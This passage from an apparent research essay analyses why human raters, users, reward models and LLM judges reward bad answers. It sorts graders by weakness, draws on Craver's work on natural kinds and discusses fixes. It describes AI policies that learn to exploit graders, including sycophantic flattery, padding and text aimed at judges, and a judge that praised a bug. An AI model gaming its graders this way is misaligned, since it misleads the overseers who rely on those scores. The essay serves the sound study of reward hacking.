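Some evidence also suggests that AI graders resemble one another. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarized. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. The models matched the human labels in only about 70–74% of cases, so both must have contradicted the label in at least 20% of cases. When one model contradicted the label, the other did too roughly four-fifths of the time. This looks like a shared machine bias, but people disagreed so often that some labels were probably wrong, and two accurate models would both contradict a wrong label.

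### Sorting graders by weakness

Another option is to sort graders by why they accept bad answers. Williams and colleagues come close to this when they list reasons users might reward harmful behaviour. Users may want validation, think only of the short term or not know what the chatbot actually did, and a few may deliberately steer it towards harm. They note that being unable to see the chatbot's actions affects all users equally, while other vulnerabilities vary from person to person.

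Four weaknesses explain many of the errors that researchers have found, and each suggests a test:

- **Missing evidence:** the verdict should improve when the grader gets the evidence.
- **Limited skill:** evidence alone won't help, but a more capable grader should do better.
- **Personal stake:** someone uninvolved should judge the same answer differently.
- **Openness to being addressed:** the verdict should change when someone removes the text aimed at the grader.

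| Grader | Missing evidence | Limited skill | Personal stake | Openness to being addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired rater | Common when time is short | Common on specialist subjects | Usually small | Probably low, since a plea for marks looks odd |
| User | Common, as with a failed booking | Common, since they had to ask | Often large | High, since the answer speaks to them |
| Reward model | Common, since it sees only the prompt and answer | Varies by task | None, but it can copy users' preferences | Unclear |
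| LLM judge | Depends on what the developer supplies | Varies by task | None | High in some judges, low in others |

In this table, hired raters have more in common with reward models than with users. The researchers who ran the reading experiment defend it in a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. Their defence relies on this similarity, because a reward model without the story can stand in for hurried raters only if a machine and a person who lack the same evidence make similar mistakes.

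Whether a grader has enough skill depends partly on the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two AI judges try the tasks they were grading, with three attempts at each. On a task about intervals, the more expensive judge succeeded once, and its own answers contained versions of a bug it had praised in someone else's. The cheaper judge succeeded all three times and resisted the exploit. The test is too small to establish a general rule, but it cost only about 3 pence for the cheaper judge and 15 pence for the other. A developer could give human raters a similar test before they grade.

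The four weaknesses don't cover every case. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first, or answers that resemble its own, doesn't clearly have any of them. Calling these cases limited skill would stretch the term to cover almost any mistake. A grader can also have several weaknesses at once. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to skip their medication may lack medical knowledge, want a particular answer and be the person the chatbot is trying to persuade.

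Two graders with the same weakness may accept different answers. A human rater who doesn't know the subject may trust a long list of references, while a small AI judge that can't do the mathematics may trust a claim that the answer is correct. Sorting graders by weakness therefore suggests where to look for exploits, but a developer still has to measure which answers each grader accepts.

### When does a shared mechanism make one category?

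Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem in classifying diseases and mental disorders. On one influential view, things belong to the same natural kind if a common mechanism explains why their properties tend to occur together. By this standard, researchers should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two underlying mechanisms, and combine major and minor depression if they turned out to share one.

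In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that mechanisms alone can't settle such questions. He says that which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins all depend partly on people's interests. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog post about the paper, quotes his view that the boundaries depend on what we want to "predict, explain, and control". Craver was writing about kinds in the sciences generally, but the same choices arise with graders.

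When causes and effects don't match one to one, it is unclear which mechanism to base the analysis on. People can acquire HIV in different ways and develop the same symptoms, while late-stage syphilis can cause quite different conditions. Both patterns occur with graders. A user's wish for approval and a reward model's imitation of past ratings can each produce a sycophantic policy, and reinforcement learning can produce stray brackets with one judge and padding with another.

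Whether human and AI graders seem to fail in the same way also depends on how much detail the description includes. Every exploit of a flawed score works the same way if described abstractly enough, but with enough detail, each grader fails differently on each task. Even within a single model, whether sycophancy counts as one mechanism or several depends on which part of the model researchers examine. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that different forms of sycophancy occupy separate regions of a model's internal activity but rely largely on the same attention heads, the components that pass information between words. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones overlap in a model's early layers and separate in later ones.

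Which parts count as the mechanism also depends on the question. Predicting which exploit will appear first requires including the policy as well as the grader, as the experiments by Lyu and colleagues showed. Estimating how much harm an exploit will do requires including whoever reads the answer after the grader has scored it.

Defenders of the mechanism view can reply that several mechanisms may together sustain one kind, so finding two mechanisms doesn't always mean there are two kinds. If so, human and AI graders could be put in a single category of exploited graders, but wouldn't have to be. Craver's argument doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because a useful category must still reflect real causes, even if more than one category does.

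### Predicting, explaining and repairing

Analysing human and AI graders together suits prediction, because the exposure formula can use any grader's false-positive rate. However, researchers have tested the formula only on LLM judges. A developer would still have to measure the rate separately for each grader, since a low rate for an LLM judge is little evidence of a low rate for users.

Sorting by weakness makes more sense when explaining why a grader accepted an answer. Suppose a user, a hired rater and a reward model all give high scores to a reply that flatters the user. The user may have enjoyed the compliment, the rater may have thought that praise was helpful, and the reward model may have learned from ratings like theirs. These are three different explanations, and two of them are for human graders. The scores alone are enough to explain why the policy then flatters more often.

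A developer needs finer distinctions to fix the problem, because the right fix depends on the cause. If a user overrates flattery because they have a personal stake, asking a rater without one may help. If the reward model has copied the user's preference, the developer can retrain it or penalise agreement directly. But if the policy has learned to work out what each grader likes, correcting one grader may not stop it from doing so, and the developer would have to test the policy with other graders, both human and AI.
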